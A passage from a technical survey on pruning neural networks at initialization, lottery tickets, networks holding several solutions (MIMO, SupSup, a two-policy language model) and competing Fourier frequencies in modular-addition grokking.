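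| Network | Dataset | Magnitude pruning after training | Best rule before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | no better than random pruning |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 59% (SNIP and SynFlow) |
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 96.5% | 89.3% (SNIP) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 67.2% | no better than random pruning |

Random pruning reached 20% on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, so the rules do help there. At higher sparsities, the rules usually beat random pruning even where they lost accuracy, but none was best on every network. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 80% sparsity reached 71.2% accuracy with SNIP and 71.0% with GraSP, versus 76.2% for the dense network. Gale and colleagues had pruned during training and lost almost no accuracy at the same sparsity.

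SNIP looked better in earlier reports, partly because their baselines were weak. Lee and colleagues reported that a 97% sparse VGG-16 reached 92.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above their dense network's 91.7%. When Frankle and colleagues repeated the test, the sparse network reached almost the same accuracy, 92.1%, but their dense network reached 93.6%.

### Shuffled masks

Frankle and colleagues then tested whether it matters which weights the rules keep within each layer. They shuffled each mask within its layers, so that every layer kept the same number of weights in random positions. For all three rules, and for magnitude pruning before training, accuracy stayed the same or improved. Drawing new starting weights made no difference. But both changes hurt magnitude pruning after training. With either one, ResNet-20 matched the dense network's accuracy only up to 49% sparsity, instead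 of 73.8%.

Shuffling improved SynFlow in some networks because SynFlow tends to delete whole neurons. At the highest sparsity in the table, SynFlow removed 31% of the neurons in ResNet-20 and 69% in ResNet-18. Shuffling cut these figures to 1% and 3.5%.

In another control, Frankle and colleagues kept the weights that each rule ranked as least important. GraSP did as well as before, which undermines its rationale. SNIP and SynFlow did worse. But reversing the ranking also changes how many weights each layer keeps, so the drop doesn't show that SNIP and SynFlow rank individual weights usefully.

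If a mask works equally well after shuffling within each layer, the pruning rule has determined only the share of weights to keep in each layer, not a particular subnetwork. For a 20-layer network with 270,000 weights, specifying a mask with 90% sparsity takes about 127,000 bits, while specifying every layer's share to the nearest percentage point takes about 133 bits in total. Networks with different shares can also perform similarly. SynFlow removed less than 30% of the weights in ResNet-20's early layers and GraSP removed more than 60%, yet the best and worst rules for pruning before training differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy.

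These controls measure average accuracy, so they cannot rule out that a few shuffled masks are exceptional. They also do not establish that the shuffled networks learn the same function.

The rules can be sensitive to individual weights. When Frankle and colleagues trained the dense network for a while before pruning, magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow produced more accurate networks, and shuffling began to reduce accuracy. Random pruning did not improve with the delay, so longer training alone doesn't explain the improvement in the other methods.

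A mask from the end of training worked well with ResNet-20's weights from step 1,000, but magnitude pruning could not choose an equally good mask until step 25,000, about 40% of the way through training. So the weights at step 1,000 were already good enough for a sparse network to succeed, but their magnitudes could not yet be used to identify which ones to keep.

### Masks made from scrambled images

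Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, independently reached similar conclusions and also tested whether the pruning methods need real data. They scrambled the pixels of the CIFAR-10 images, assigned random labels and used this corrupted data to make the pruning masks. They then trained the sparse networks on the real images. SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets reset to their starting weights all performed as well with these masks as with masks made from real data. Rearranging the masks within layers did not reduce performance either.

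They concluded that only the number of weights kept in each layer mattered, so they set those numbers by a formula and chose which weights to keep at random. In a ResNet with L layers, the share kept in layer l is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), except in the last layer, which keeps 30%. In a 32-layer network, the first layer keeps about 3.5 times the share that the 16th does. The table gives test accuracies for ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, where the dense network reached 94.62%.

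| Mask and weights | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 98% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, starting weights | 92.81% | 91.20% | 87.94% |
| GraSP, starting weights | 92.79% | 91.80% | 89.21% |
| Mask from the trained network, starting weights | 92.61% | 91.37% | 88.92% |
| Random positions, preset layer shares, starting weights | 92.97% | 91.60% | 89.10% |
| Learning rate rewinding (mask and weights from the trained network) | 94.14% | 93.02% | 90.83% |

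Random masks did about as well as any method that used the starting weights. On the harder TinyImageNet, at 98% sparsity, they reached 43.93% accuracy, against 39.43% for GraSP and 32.09% for SNIP. They were also more reliable. In a VGG19 at 98% sparsity on CIFAR-10, random masks averaged 92.45%, while SNIP averaged 81.37% with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs.

Learning rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights, was the exception. When Su and colleagues shuffled those weights among the surviving positions in each layer, accuracy at 90% sparsity fell from 94.14% to 92.38%, about the level of the other methods. It fell to 93.01% when they instead used only half of the images to make the mask.

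These results seem to conflict with those of Morcos and colleagues, whose tickets did worse after shuffling within layers. Su and colleagues point out that those tickets started from partly trained weights. If that explains the difference, particular positions within a layer matter once training has given them different roles. The small digit networks in the original lottery ticket experiments remain a counterexample, because redrawing their starting weights made them perform worse.

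### Random pruning in large networks

Random masks improve further as networks grow. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, trained randomly pruned ResNets of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10. Randomly pruned networks with 20 or 32 layers rarely matched their dense versions, even at 10% or 20% sparsity, but those with 56 or 110 layers did so at 60% to 70% sparsity. Widening the 20-layer network had a similar effect.

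The layer shares mattered most in small networks. The best choice was ERK, a formula under which the share kept in a convolutional layer is proportional to

(n_in + n_out + w + h) / (n_in × n_out × w × h)

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of input and output channels, and w and h are the width and height of the filters. With 3 × 3 filters, a layer with 16 input and 16 output channels keeps about 4.5 times the share of a layer with 64 of each. Random masks with these shares did better than random masks with the shares that SNIP or GraSP would have chosen. In the largest networks, even removing the same share from every layer worked about as well.

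A randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 was about as accurate on ImageNet as the dense version when its layer shares were set by a variant of ERK that leaves the last layer dense. It outperformed the dense version with the best choice of layer shares. But Liu and colleagues trained the sparse networks for 100 epochs and the dense ones for 90, which may explain some of the advantage.

If almost any sufficiently large subset of the connections can learn the task, a test before training would find little difference between such subsets. This fits redundancy better than competition between a few good subnetworks and many poor ones. But it applies only at moderate sparsity. In the smaller networks, and at high sparsity, random masks still perform much worse than masks made after training.

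### The information in a mask

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, proposed an explanation for this shortfall. When an algorithm uses data to decide which weights to keep, the mask becomes a list of learned yes-or-no settings, which they count as additional parameters. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the effective parameter count is

p_eff = I(m; D) + E‖m‖₁

The first term is the mutual information between the mask m and the training data D, which is the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. The second term is the expected number of weights that remain after pruning.

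Two networks with the same sparsity can have very different effective parameter counts. Suppose pruning leaves 50,000 of a million weights. If the mask doesn't depend on the data, as with SynFlow, the effective parameter count is about 50,000. Specifying any such mask takes up to 286,000 bits. If all of those bits reflected the data, the count would be about 336,000, almost seven times as high.

The theorem concerns networks that fit noisy training labels. Let σ² be the variance of the noise, n the number of training examples and d the number of dimensions in each input. If a network f has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε, then with high probability, and again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

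Lip(f) ≥ ε √(nd / p_eff)

Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. When it is high, a tiny change to an image can change the output a lot. In the example above, the information in the mask could lower the minimum by a factor of about 2.6, the square root of 6.7.

The proof has four steps:

1. To get below the noise level, the network's outputs must correlate with the noise in the training labels.
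2. On high-dimensional data, a smooth function picked without looking at the labels almost certainly has very little correlation with their noise.
3. Picking the function after seeing the data can increase the correlation, but the possible increase depends on how many bits the function shares with the data.
4. Those bits must be either in the mask or in the values of the surviving weights, so p_eff limits their number.

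A very sparse network with a data-independent mask thus has too few effective parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is why winning tickets can exist at initialization but are so hard to find before training. Testing every possible subnetwork on the data would not get around the bound, because choosing the best one would put a lot of information about the data into the mask.

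They suggest that pruning near initialization may be infeasible, which goes further than the theorem does. The theorem requires the mask to depend on the data, but it doesn't require training the dense network's weights. Learning a supermask, for example, puts information about the data into the mask while the weights stay fixed. The bound also concerns smoothness, not test accuracy, and having enough effective parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth fit. The bound doesn't cover large language models that see each piece of text only once, since they don't fit the noise in their training data as the theorem assumes.

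The bound does not settle whether training selects a solution or builds one. A Bayesian mixture also needs data to shift weight between hypotheses, so the information in a mask could reflect a choice among finished candidates. It could equally reflect which connections became useful as training changed them. However, SNIP and GraSP have access to the data at the start. This counts against finished candidates, because one could rank the hypotheses in a mixture immediately by checking their forecasts against that data.

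Kumar and colleagues could calculate the mutual information between a mask and the data only in a network with 21 parameters and six training examples. In that network, masks from iterative magnitude pruning and from magnitude pruning after training shared more information with the data than masks from SNIP and GraSP. For larger networks, the researchers measured how much noisy data a sparse network could memorize. One test used 30 random points with random labels and averaged the results over 250 networks. Others used noisy versions of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. At the same sparsity, networks from iterative magnitude pruning memorized the most.

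They also tracked how closely a network's outputs followed the noise in its labels. This correlation rose during each round of training and fell after each round of pruning, which may help explain why pruning in many small steps works better than pruning all at once. The results agree with the theory, but memorization is an indirect measure of the information in a mask. A network pruned before training might memorize less because its mask leaves a bottleneck in one layer, whatever information the mask contains.

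### Results from 2025 and 2026

Pruning rules that score the weights once, before training, still underperform in recent work. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) tested three such rules in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled next. All three clearly beat random sparsity but did moderately worse than both the dense network and networks pruned after a first round of training. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) likewise reports better results when importance scores can change during training.

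*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* made more progress on the shuffling problem. Its method learns a probability of keeping each weight, then keeps the weights with the highest probabilities. The main version prunes shortly after training begins, but a variant prunes at initialization. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, shuffling the mask, redrawing the weights or keeping the lowest-probability weights all reduced accuracy, especially at high sparsity. A method can therefore find particular useful weights before training, a possibility that Frankle and colleagues had left open. But it finds them through a search guided by data, as the theory of Kumar and colleagues would suggest, rather than by ranking the weights of the untrained network.

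Other researchers apply these rules to networks already trained on large datasets. In *A Second-Order Perspective on Pruning at Initialization and Knowledge Transfer*, Iurada, Occhiena and Tommasi (2025) found that a pre-trained vision model pruned with data from one task could still perform other tasks. They attribute this to the favorable loss landscape that pre-training creates. The mask therefore need not isolate a solution to the task that supplied the data.

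Earlier training gives a pruned network an advantage, but heavy pruning can erase it. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared language models pruned from a larger trained model with models that started from random weights. With equal amounts of training text, the pruned models did better when half of the original model had been removed. Their lead shrank with heavier pruning and disappeared when about 81% had been removed.

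## Networks built to hold several solutions

Researchers have also built networks that certainly hold several solutions, either by training one network to do several tasks at once or by storing several masks for it. In these networks, researchers can measure coexisting solutions and learn what is needed to keep them separate.

### Several images in, several answers out

Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, gave an image classifier M inputs and M outputs, a design they called MIMO ("multi-input multi-output"). Only the input and output layers change. The first layer takes M images stacked together, and M separate output layers, or heads, take the last hidden layer's output. This adds about 0.03% to the number of weights.

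During training, the M images are independent random draws, and head m has to label image m. The loss adds up the heads' errors:

L = −Σₘ log p(yₘ | x₁, …, x_M)

The image in one position carries no information about the label of the image in another, so each head predicts best by ignoring every image except its own. To classify a new image, the user feeds in M copies of it and averages the M predictions.

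Havasi and colleagues compared MIMO with a "naive multihead" network, which has several heads but takes only one image. Its heads gave nearly identical predictions on every test image. The MIMO heads disagreed with one another about as often as separately trained networks do.

They also looked for the subnetworks inside the network by varying one input image, holding the others fixed, and measuring how much the signal entering each neuron changed. Almost all of the 8,190 signals in a 28-layer ResNet responded to one image and barely to the others. The network had split into separate parts without a mask. In a small convolutional network, they moved the input and output layers of one subnetwork along a straight line towards those of another, and accuracy dropped along the way. This comparison covers only the input and output layers because the subnetworks share the layers in the middle.

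The table gives test accuracies. MIMO used three subnetworks on the CIFAR datasets and two on ImageNet, and each ensemble contains four separate networks.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Naive multihead | MIMO | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 79.5% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.6% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

On CIFAR-100, MIMO got about three quarters of the ensemble's gain while using only as much compute to run as one network. Havasi and colleagues describe the subnetworks as separate winning tickets. This usage is looser than the 2018 definition, because the subnetworks were trained together rather than alone.

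### How many fit

Accuracy peaked with two to four subnetworks. Beyond that, the accuracy each subnetwork lost by having less capacity outweighed the gain from averaging in another prediction. The ResNet-50 used on ImageNet lacked the capacity for even two independent subnetworks. To get the result in the table, Havasi and colleagues fed the same image to both inputs 60% of the time, which let the subnetworks share features. *Ex uno plures* (2021) reports that three subnetworks can already reduce accuracy significantly in a ResNet18.

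In *Towards efficient feature sharing in MIMO architectures*, Sun, Ramé and colleagues (2022) explained why so few subnetworks fit in one network. In a small network trained on CIFAR-100, almost every feature served only one of the two subnetworks. This separation reduces the number of weights each subnetwork can use. Two successive layers of 100 neurons each are connected by 10,000 weights. If the layers are divided equally between two completely separate subnetworks, each gets 50 neurons per layer and therefore 2,500 weights, and the other 5,000 weights have to be zero. With four subnetworks, each gets 625 weights, a sixteenth of the total. Each subnetwork also has to learn its own copy of generic features, such as edge detectors, that all of them need.

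Sun and colleagues then made it possible for the two heads to use the same features without confusing the images. They used MixMo, a variant of MIMO that combines patches from two images, and added an "unmixing" step that passes each head only the features that came from its own image. The table gives CIFAR-100 results for the small network. The sharing rate measures how much the two heads rely on the same features.

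| Version | Average of both heads | One head alone | Sharing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMo | 74.8% | 71.6% | 4.9% |
| With unmixing and matched input layers | 79.0% | 79.0% | 99.4% |
| With unmixing that fades out during training | 79.0% | 76.7% | 64.4% |

In the second row the subnetworks have become identical, so averaging them gains nothing, but this single solution is still more accurate than the two separate ones were together. Unmixing without matched input layers was unstable and less accurate. In a network with wider layers, the single solution led the two separate ones by only 0.2 points, and the fading version was slightly better than either. Sun and colleagues point out that once the obstacle to sharing is gone, nothing requires the subnetworks to differ.

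Designers can get around the limit by letting solutions overlap. *Virtual neural networks* (2026) splits several networks into blocks and assembles many "virtual" networks from them, all trained together. For example, four blocks with three versions each can make 81 combinations. But like the count of masks in the ten-neuron example, this count may overstate the number of different solutions, because combinations that share most of their blocks may compute much the same function.

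### One random network and 2,500 masks

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) introduced SupSup, a method for training one network on many tasks in sequence. Ordinary networks tend to lose earlier skills when training on a new task changes their weights. SupSup avoids this by keeping the network's random weights fixed and learning a separate supermask for each task, much as edge-popup does for a single task.

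If the user says which task an image belongs to, SupSup applies that task's mask. Otherwise it has to work out the task from the image. It gives each of the k masks a coefficient αᵢ, initially 1/k, and runs the network with a blend of all the masks:

p(α) = f(x, W ⊙ Σᵢ αᵢMᵢ)

Here W is the fixed random weights and Mᵢ is the mask for task i. The right mask should produce a confident prediction, so SupSup calculates how raising each mask's coefficient would change the output's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The fastest version computes a single gradient and picks the mask whose coefficient, if raised, would lower the entropy most.

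Wortsman and colleagues made 2,500 tasks from the MNIST digits by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each. Using one image and a single gradient to identify the task, SupSup was 93.45% accurate after learning all 2,500, compared with 94.71% for networks trained separately for each task. In a harder version that withheld the task labels during training as well as testing, its final accuracy was 92.54%. SupSup could also tell apart 36 rotations of the digits, spaced 10 degrees apart, but it needed a batch of 128 images and a slower search that rules out half the tasks at each step.

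With 500 output neurons, the network has about 315,000 weights, which take up about 1.3 megabytes. At one bit per weight, 2,500 masks take up about 99 megabytes. As with a single supermask, the information about the tasks is in the masks, which are stored outside the network. As *ImpressLearn* (2022) points out, masks learned this way can't interfere with one another, but for the same reason no task can benefit from another. Wortsman and colleagues did get some transfer, though, by starting each new mask from the average of the earlier ones. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that goes further by combining finished masks while learning a new task, then storing the combination as another mask.

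Wortsman and colleagues say one can read αᵢ as the belief that mask i is the right one. This does not make SupSup a Bayesian mixture, because blending masks inside a network is different from averaging their predictions. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights of 1 and −1, and outputs its total weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A mask that keeps only the first connection gives max(0, 1) = 1, and a mask that keeps only the second gives max(0, −1) = 0. The average of these outputs is 0.5, but an equal blend of the two masks gives max(0, 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.

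Depth causes the same problem even without any nonlinearity. If one mask keeps two successive connections of weight 1 and another removes both, their outputs for an input of 1 average 0.5, but the blended network halves the input twice and outputs 0.25. Its prediction may not resemble that of any of the 2,500 networks it was made from. SupSup uses the blend only to search for the right mask, then discards it.

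The coefficients also depend on how confident each mask's predictions are, whereas Bayesian mixture weights depend on how well each component predicts the data. SupSup would therefore select a mask that is confidently wrong. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the task fails when networks are overconfident about the wrong task, and that this limits SupSup on harder and less uniform problems.

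### Bayes and gradient descent on the same mixture

Suppose a network did contain a true mixture, with fixed hypotheses and trainable mixture weights. Gradient descent would still not update those weights as Bayes' rule does. Networks usually store such weights as unrestricted numbers zᵢ, called logits, and convert them with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

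wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The mixture gives an observation the probability p = Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ, and training tries to raise log p. Raising zᵢ slightly changes wⱼ at the rate −wᵢwⱼ for every other hypothesis j, and changes wᵢ itself at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ). Putting these into the derivative gives

∂ log p / ∂zᵢ = wᵢpᵢ/p − wᵢ = rᵢ − wᵢ

where rᵢ = wᵢpᵢ/p is exactly the weight that Bayes' rule would assign after the observation. So the gradient points from the present weight towards the Bayesian one. But the step applies to the logit, and the weight itself moves much less.

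In the earlier example of the machine that prints 1s, A (forecast 0.9) starts with a weight of 0.01 and B (forecast 0.6) with 0.99. After the machine prints a single 1, Bayes' rule raises A's weight to 0.009/0.603, or 0.0149. A gradient step of size 1 raises A's logit by 0.0049 and lowers B's by the same amount, which brings A's weight to only 0.0101. The table repeats the calculation for other starting weights.

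| A's weight before | After Bayes' rule | After one gradient step | Ratio of A to B, Bayes | Ratio of A to B, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0149 | 0.0101 | × 1.5 | × 1.010 |
| 0.50 | 0.6000 | 0.5498 | × 1.5 | × 1.221 |
| 0.99 | 0.9933 | 0.9901 | × 1.5 | × 1.007 |

Under Bayes' rule, each 1 multiplies the ratio by 1.5 whatever the weights are. The gradient step depends on the weights and is smallest when one hypothesis dominates. A therefore overtakes B after twelve 1s under Bayes' rule but after more than 110 under gradient descent. A larger step size doesn't fix this, because the size needed to match Bayes' rule at the first observation, about 41, would multiply the ratio by several thousand at equal weights.

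The mismatch comes from the softmax and the plain gradient step. Other ways of representing and stepping the weights reproduce Bayes' rule exactly. The derivative of log p with respect to wᵢ itself is pᵢ/p, and the update

wᵢ ← wᵢ + wᵢ(pᵢ/p − 1) = wᵢpᵢ/p

is Bayes' rule. For A, it gives 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.4925, or 0.0149. This is also what expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting mixtures, does with a single observation when the hypotheses are fixed. Xu and Jordan (1995), in *On Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures*, showed that an EM step is the gradient multiplied by a matrix. Helmbold, Schapire and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of New and Old Algorithms for a Mixture Estimation Problem*, derived a family of updates that includes the usual EM step at a step size of 1. Another rule, exponentiated gradient, which *Transformers Learn Latent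 Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) derives for mixture weights, multiplies each weight by the exponential of its derivative and rescales. It would take A to 0.0163, close to Bayes' rule but slightly too far.

The two methods can give different answers even after many observations. Suppose the machine prints 1s three quarters of the time, so neither hypothesis is right. Bayes' rule eventually puts nearly all the weight on B, the less wrong of the two, and forecasts 0.6. Small gradient steps settle near equal weights and forecast 0.75, because they optimize the blend rather than select the best single hypothesis.

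*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) compares Bayes' rule to natural selection without variation, since the hypotheses stay fixed. In a network, the hypotheses would normally be trainable too. The derivative of log p with respect to a parameter θ of hypothesis i is rᵢ times the derivative of log pᵢ, so each hypothesis's gradient is scaled by its Bayesian weight rᵢ. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes the same weighting in EM for trainable mixtures.

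This makes things much worse for a minority hypothesis. If A and B each store their forecast as one trainable logit, and gradient descent uses steps of size 1 throughout, B gets over 98% of the learning signal and improves quickly. By the ninth 1, B's forecast has passed A's. A's mixture weight has risen only to 0.0103, and it falls from then on. The exact numbers depend on the step sizes and on how B stores its forecast, but a small starting share slows a hypothesis both in gaining weight and in learning.

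### A language model made of two characters

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model in which training does shift weight between existing solutions. They wrote two policies, or rules for responding, called Alice and Bob. Every question had a label, A or B. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on 1,500 sample responses, each opening with the name of its policy. The trained model used each name about half the time and then followed that policy.

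Barzdukas and colleagues next applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of any particular name. The model began answering as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B. The model could answer about 65% of the questions before any of this training, so it had the ability throughout. In a version with 27 billion weights, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on label A and again fell to zero on label B.

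If training had only moved weight from Bob to Alice, accuracy on label A should have doubled, but it did not. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to their scoring, which always took the model's most likely response and so magnified small imbalances between the two names. In preliminary runs that sampled responses at random, accuracy rose from 30% to 60%, as expected if Alice's own accuracy stayed at 60% while its weight rose from one half to one.

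The method also worked with twenty policies, each of which answered questions under three of six labels. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three. In another experiment, each policy refused questions dated after its cutoff year, and the starting model mostly used the 2024 cutoff. Training on questions from 2025 moved 81% of the responses to the 2025 policy. Further training on questions from 2026 moved 96% to the 2026 policy, and accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero.

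Barzdukas and colleagues also analyzed an idealized version with fixed policies and softmax weights. Each logit changes at the rate wᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄), where Rᵢ is the policy's average reward and R̄ is the average for the whole mixture. They proved that policies below the highest reward eventually lose all their weight. When two policies tie for the highest reward, the ratio of their weights shifts further toward the one that started with more, whereas Bayes' rule would leave the ratio between two equally good hypotheses unchanged.

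### What kept the solutions apart

The four tests from the first section give different results for the three designs.

| Test | MIMO | SupSup | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different functions | Yes | Yes, one per task | Yes, by design |
| Each works before selection | No, they all train together | Yes, once its mask is learned | Yes, after the first round of training |
| Identifiable weights on predictions | Yes, fixed at 1/M | No, the coefficients apply to masks | Yes, the frequency of each name |
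| Weights follow success, candidates stay fixed | No, the weights never change | No, they follow confidence | Approximately |

MIMO has the best evidence of physically separate solutions, since different neurons respond to different images. But its subnetworks don't compete. Each has its own head, and the final average weights them equally however well they perform. SupSup chooses among finished solutions, but the masks are outside the network and have to be applied one at a time to get an answer. Alice and Bob come closest to a Bayesian mixture, but the evidence is only behavioral. Barzdukas and colleagues did not look for separate parts of the network that implement the two policies, and the policies probably share most of the machinery for answering questions.

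These results show that one network can hold a few separate classifiers, and that a random network can serve thousands of tasks if someone stores the masks. That makes it harder to argue that a trained network lacks the capacity for rival solutions. Whether it contains them depends on training, and in each of these cases the designers deliberately kept the solutions distinct: MIMO used unrelated images with separate labels, SupSup used frozen weights and separately learned masks, and Alice and Bob were given contradictory sample responses.

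An ordinary image classifier has one input image, one label and one output, and training can change every weight. The naive multihead network is close to this case, and its heads converged on one solution. The MixMo subnetworks also converged on one solution once they could share features, and in the smaller network the shared solution was better. Language models are a partial exception because they learn from text by many writers who contradict one another. Barzdukas and colleagues relate their work to the idea that such training produces a mixture of "personas". Training on contradictory text favors representing different writers, but it doesn't require a separate subnetwork for each.

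## Competing sub-solutions in modular addition

Parts of a network can compete even during ordinary training, and researchers have studied this most closely in modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus p of 11, the numbers run from 0 to 10, so 8 + 6 makes 3. The task has only p² possible questions, and researchers know how trained networks answer them, so they can follow each part of the solution through training.

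### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method from the weights of a small transformer trained with p = 113:

1. Place each number a on a circle, at the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go around the circle.
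2. Add the angles of the two numbers with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct, and add up the scores from several frequencies.

Frequencies k and p − k describe the same circle, so there are 5 distinct frequencies for p = 11 and 56 for p = 113. The table gives the scores for 8 + 6 with p = 11.

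| Candidate answers | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.14 | 1.11 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.42 | −0.65 | −0.96 | −1.20 |
| 0 and 6 | −0.14 | −0.96 | 0.42 | −0.69 |
| 7 and 10 | −0.65 | −0.14 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 8 and 9 | −0.96 | 0.84 | −0.65 | −0.77 |

Each wave ranks 3 first, but by only 0.16. The waves have different runners-up, so adding them widens the lead to 1.89. The softmax function then converts these scores, or logits, into probabilities. Multiplying a single wave by 10 gives the correct answer a probability of 71%, while dividing the same total strength equally among the three waves gives it 99.6%.

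Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of its 56 frequencies. A weighted sum of waves at those five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing the five reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

### Late generalization

Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon answered all of these correctly but did poorly on the rest until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late generalization grokking.

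The waves developed gradually, although accuracy jumped suddenly. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five important frequencies and with those five removed. Both measures changed steadily before the jump. The researchers divided training into memorization, formation of the waves, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorized answers. The jump came during the cleanup, after the waves had formed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorized answers as noise that hampers the general method until the cleanup. For thousands of epochs, one network contains both a general method and remnants of memorization, and both affect the same logits.

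### Which frequencies survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, asked why only some frequencies last. Their network had p = 59 and therefore 29 frequencies. It represented each number n by an embedding Eₙ, a list of 128 trainable numbers that starts out random, and passed two embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They measured the strength of each frequency by

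signal of k = ‖Fₖ‖², where Fₖ = Σₙ e^(−2πikn/p) Eₙ

(In the exponent, i is the square root of −1.) A random embedding contains every frequency in roughly equal amounts. After training, three to five frequencies had strong signals and formed clear circles, while the signals at the other frequencies had shrunk almost to zero.

To measure the effect of the starting signal, Ding and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of ten initial embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training pairs. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and how often it survived was 0.85. They also enlarged or shrank one frequency before training. A frequency much stronger than the average survived almost every time, and one much weaker rarely did, so starting size has a causal effect on survival.

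It does not determine the outcome alone. The change in a frequency's signal over the first few steps also helped predict survival, and a classifier using both measures was right 83.8% of the time. But with only three to five survivors among 29 frequencies, always predicting death would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The classifier's accuracy is therefore informative only if Ding and colleagues balanced the numbers of surviving and dying frequencies.

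Some frequencies happen to start closer to a true circle, the shape the finished solution needs, but Ding and colleagues found no clear evidence that these survive more often. If training selected the best ready-made solution, initial roundness should matter at least as much as initial size.

The random embedding does, in a sense, contain perfect circles. When Ding and colleagues froze it and trained only the later layers, test loss fell sharply once each number's embedding had at least 59 entries. At that size, the 59 random embeddings are almost certainly linearly independent, so some weighted sums of their entries trace a perfect circle of any frequency. Other weighted sums can give the 59 numbers any other values, so the random embedding, like the random weights used with supermasks, is flexible enough to supply almost anything.

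More frequencies survived as Ding and colleagues lengthened the embeddings from 16 to 128 entries, and fewer survived as they strengthened weight decay from a low level. Without weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalize. The learning rule also matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts how many frequencies a network needs to recover 95% of its test accuracy, and reports 6.7 for ordinary backpropagation with Adam and 9.3 for DFC, an alternative learning rule.

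### The fitted equations

Ding and colleagues next tried to describe the competition with equations from ecology. The Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey include products of the two populations. With similar products for all pairs of frequencies, the equations fitted the data closely but became unstable when used to predict a whole run. A simpler linear system worked better:

dx/dt = Ax + b

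Here x lists the 29 signals. When frequency j is strong, frequency i grows faster if the entry in row i and column j of A is positive, and more slowly if it is negative. The fits contained both cooperative and competitive pairs.

The full system has 870 adjustable parameters, so a close fit is not surprising. Ding and colleagues also fitted a sparse version, with most coefficients set to zero, and it still followed the signals reasonably well. They fitted only the first 1,000 steps because weight decay dominates after that. Even a sparse fit only describes how the signals move together, so a negative coefficient does not prove that one circle suppresses another.

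These equations differ from Bayesian updating because the constant term b allows a signal to grow from zero. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a mixture weight of zero can never recover, because each update multiplies the old weight. Consistent with the equations, when Ding and colleagues started a network with two strong frequencies and almost nothing at the others, training sometimes revived one of the others.

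### The race inside a neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived the early competition from the training equations of a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron adds its input weights for a and b, applies an activation function and multiplies its output weights, one for each candidate answer, by the result. In experiments with p = 23, 512 neurons and ReLU activations, which replace negative sums with zero, every neuron ended with a single frequency. For the theory, they instead used neurons that square the sum.

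Any starting weights are a sum of waves. Take the wave of frequency k in a neuron's input weights, u cos(wn + φ), and the one in its output weights, v cos(wn + ψ). Here u and v are the sizes of the waves, and φ and ψ are their phases, or how far each is shifted. Squaring the summed input weights produces the cross term

2u² cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + φ) = u² [cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b))]

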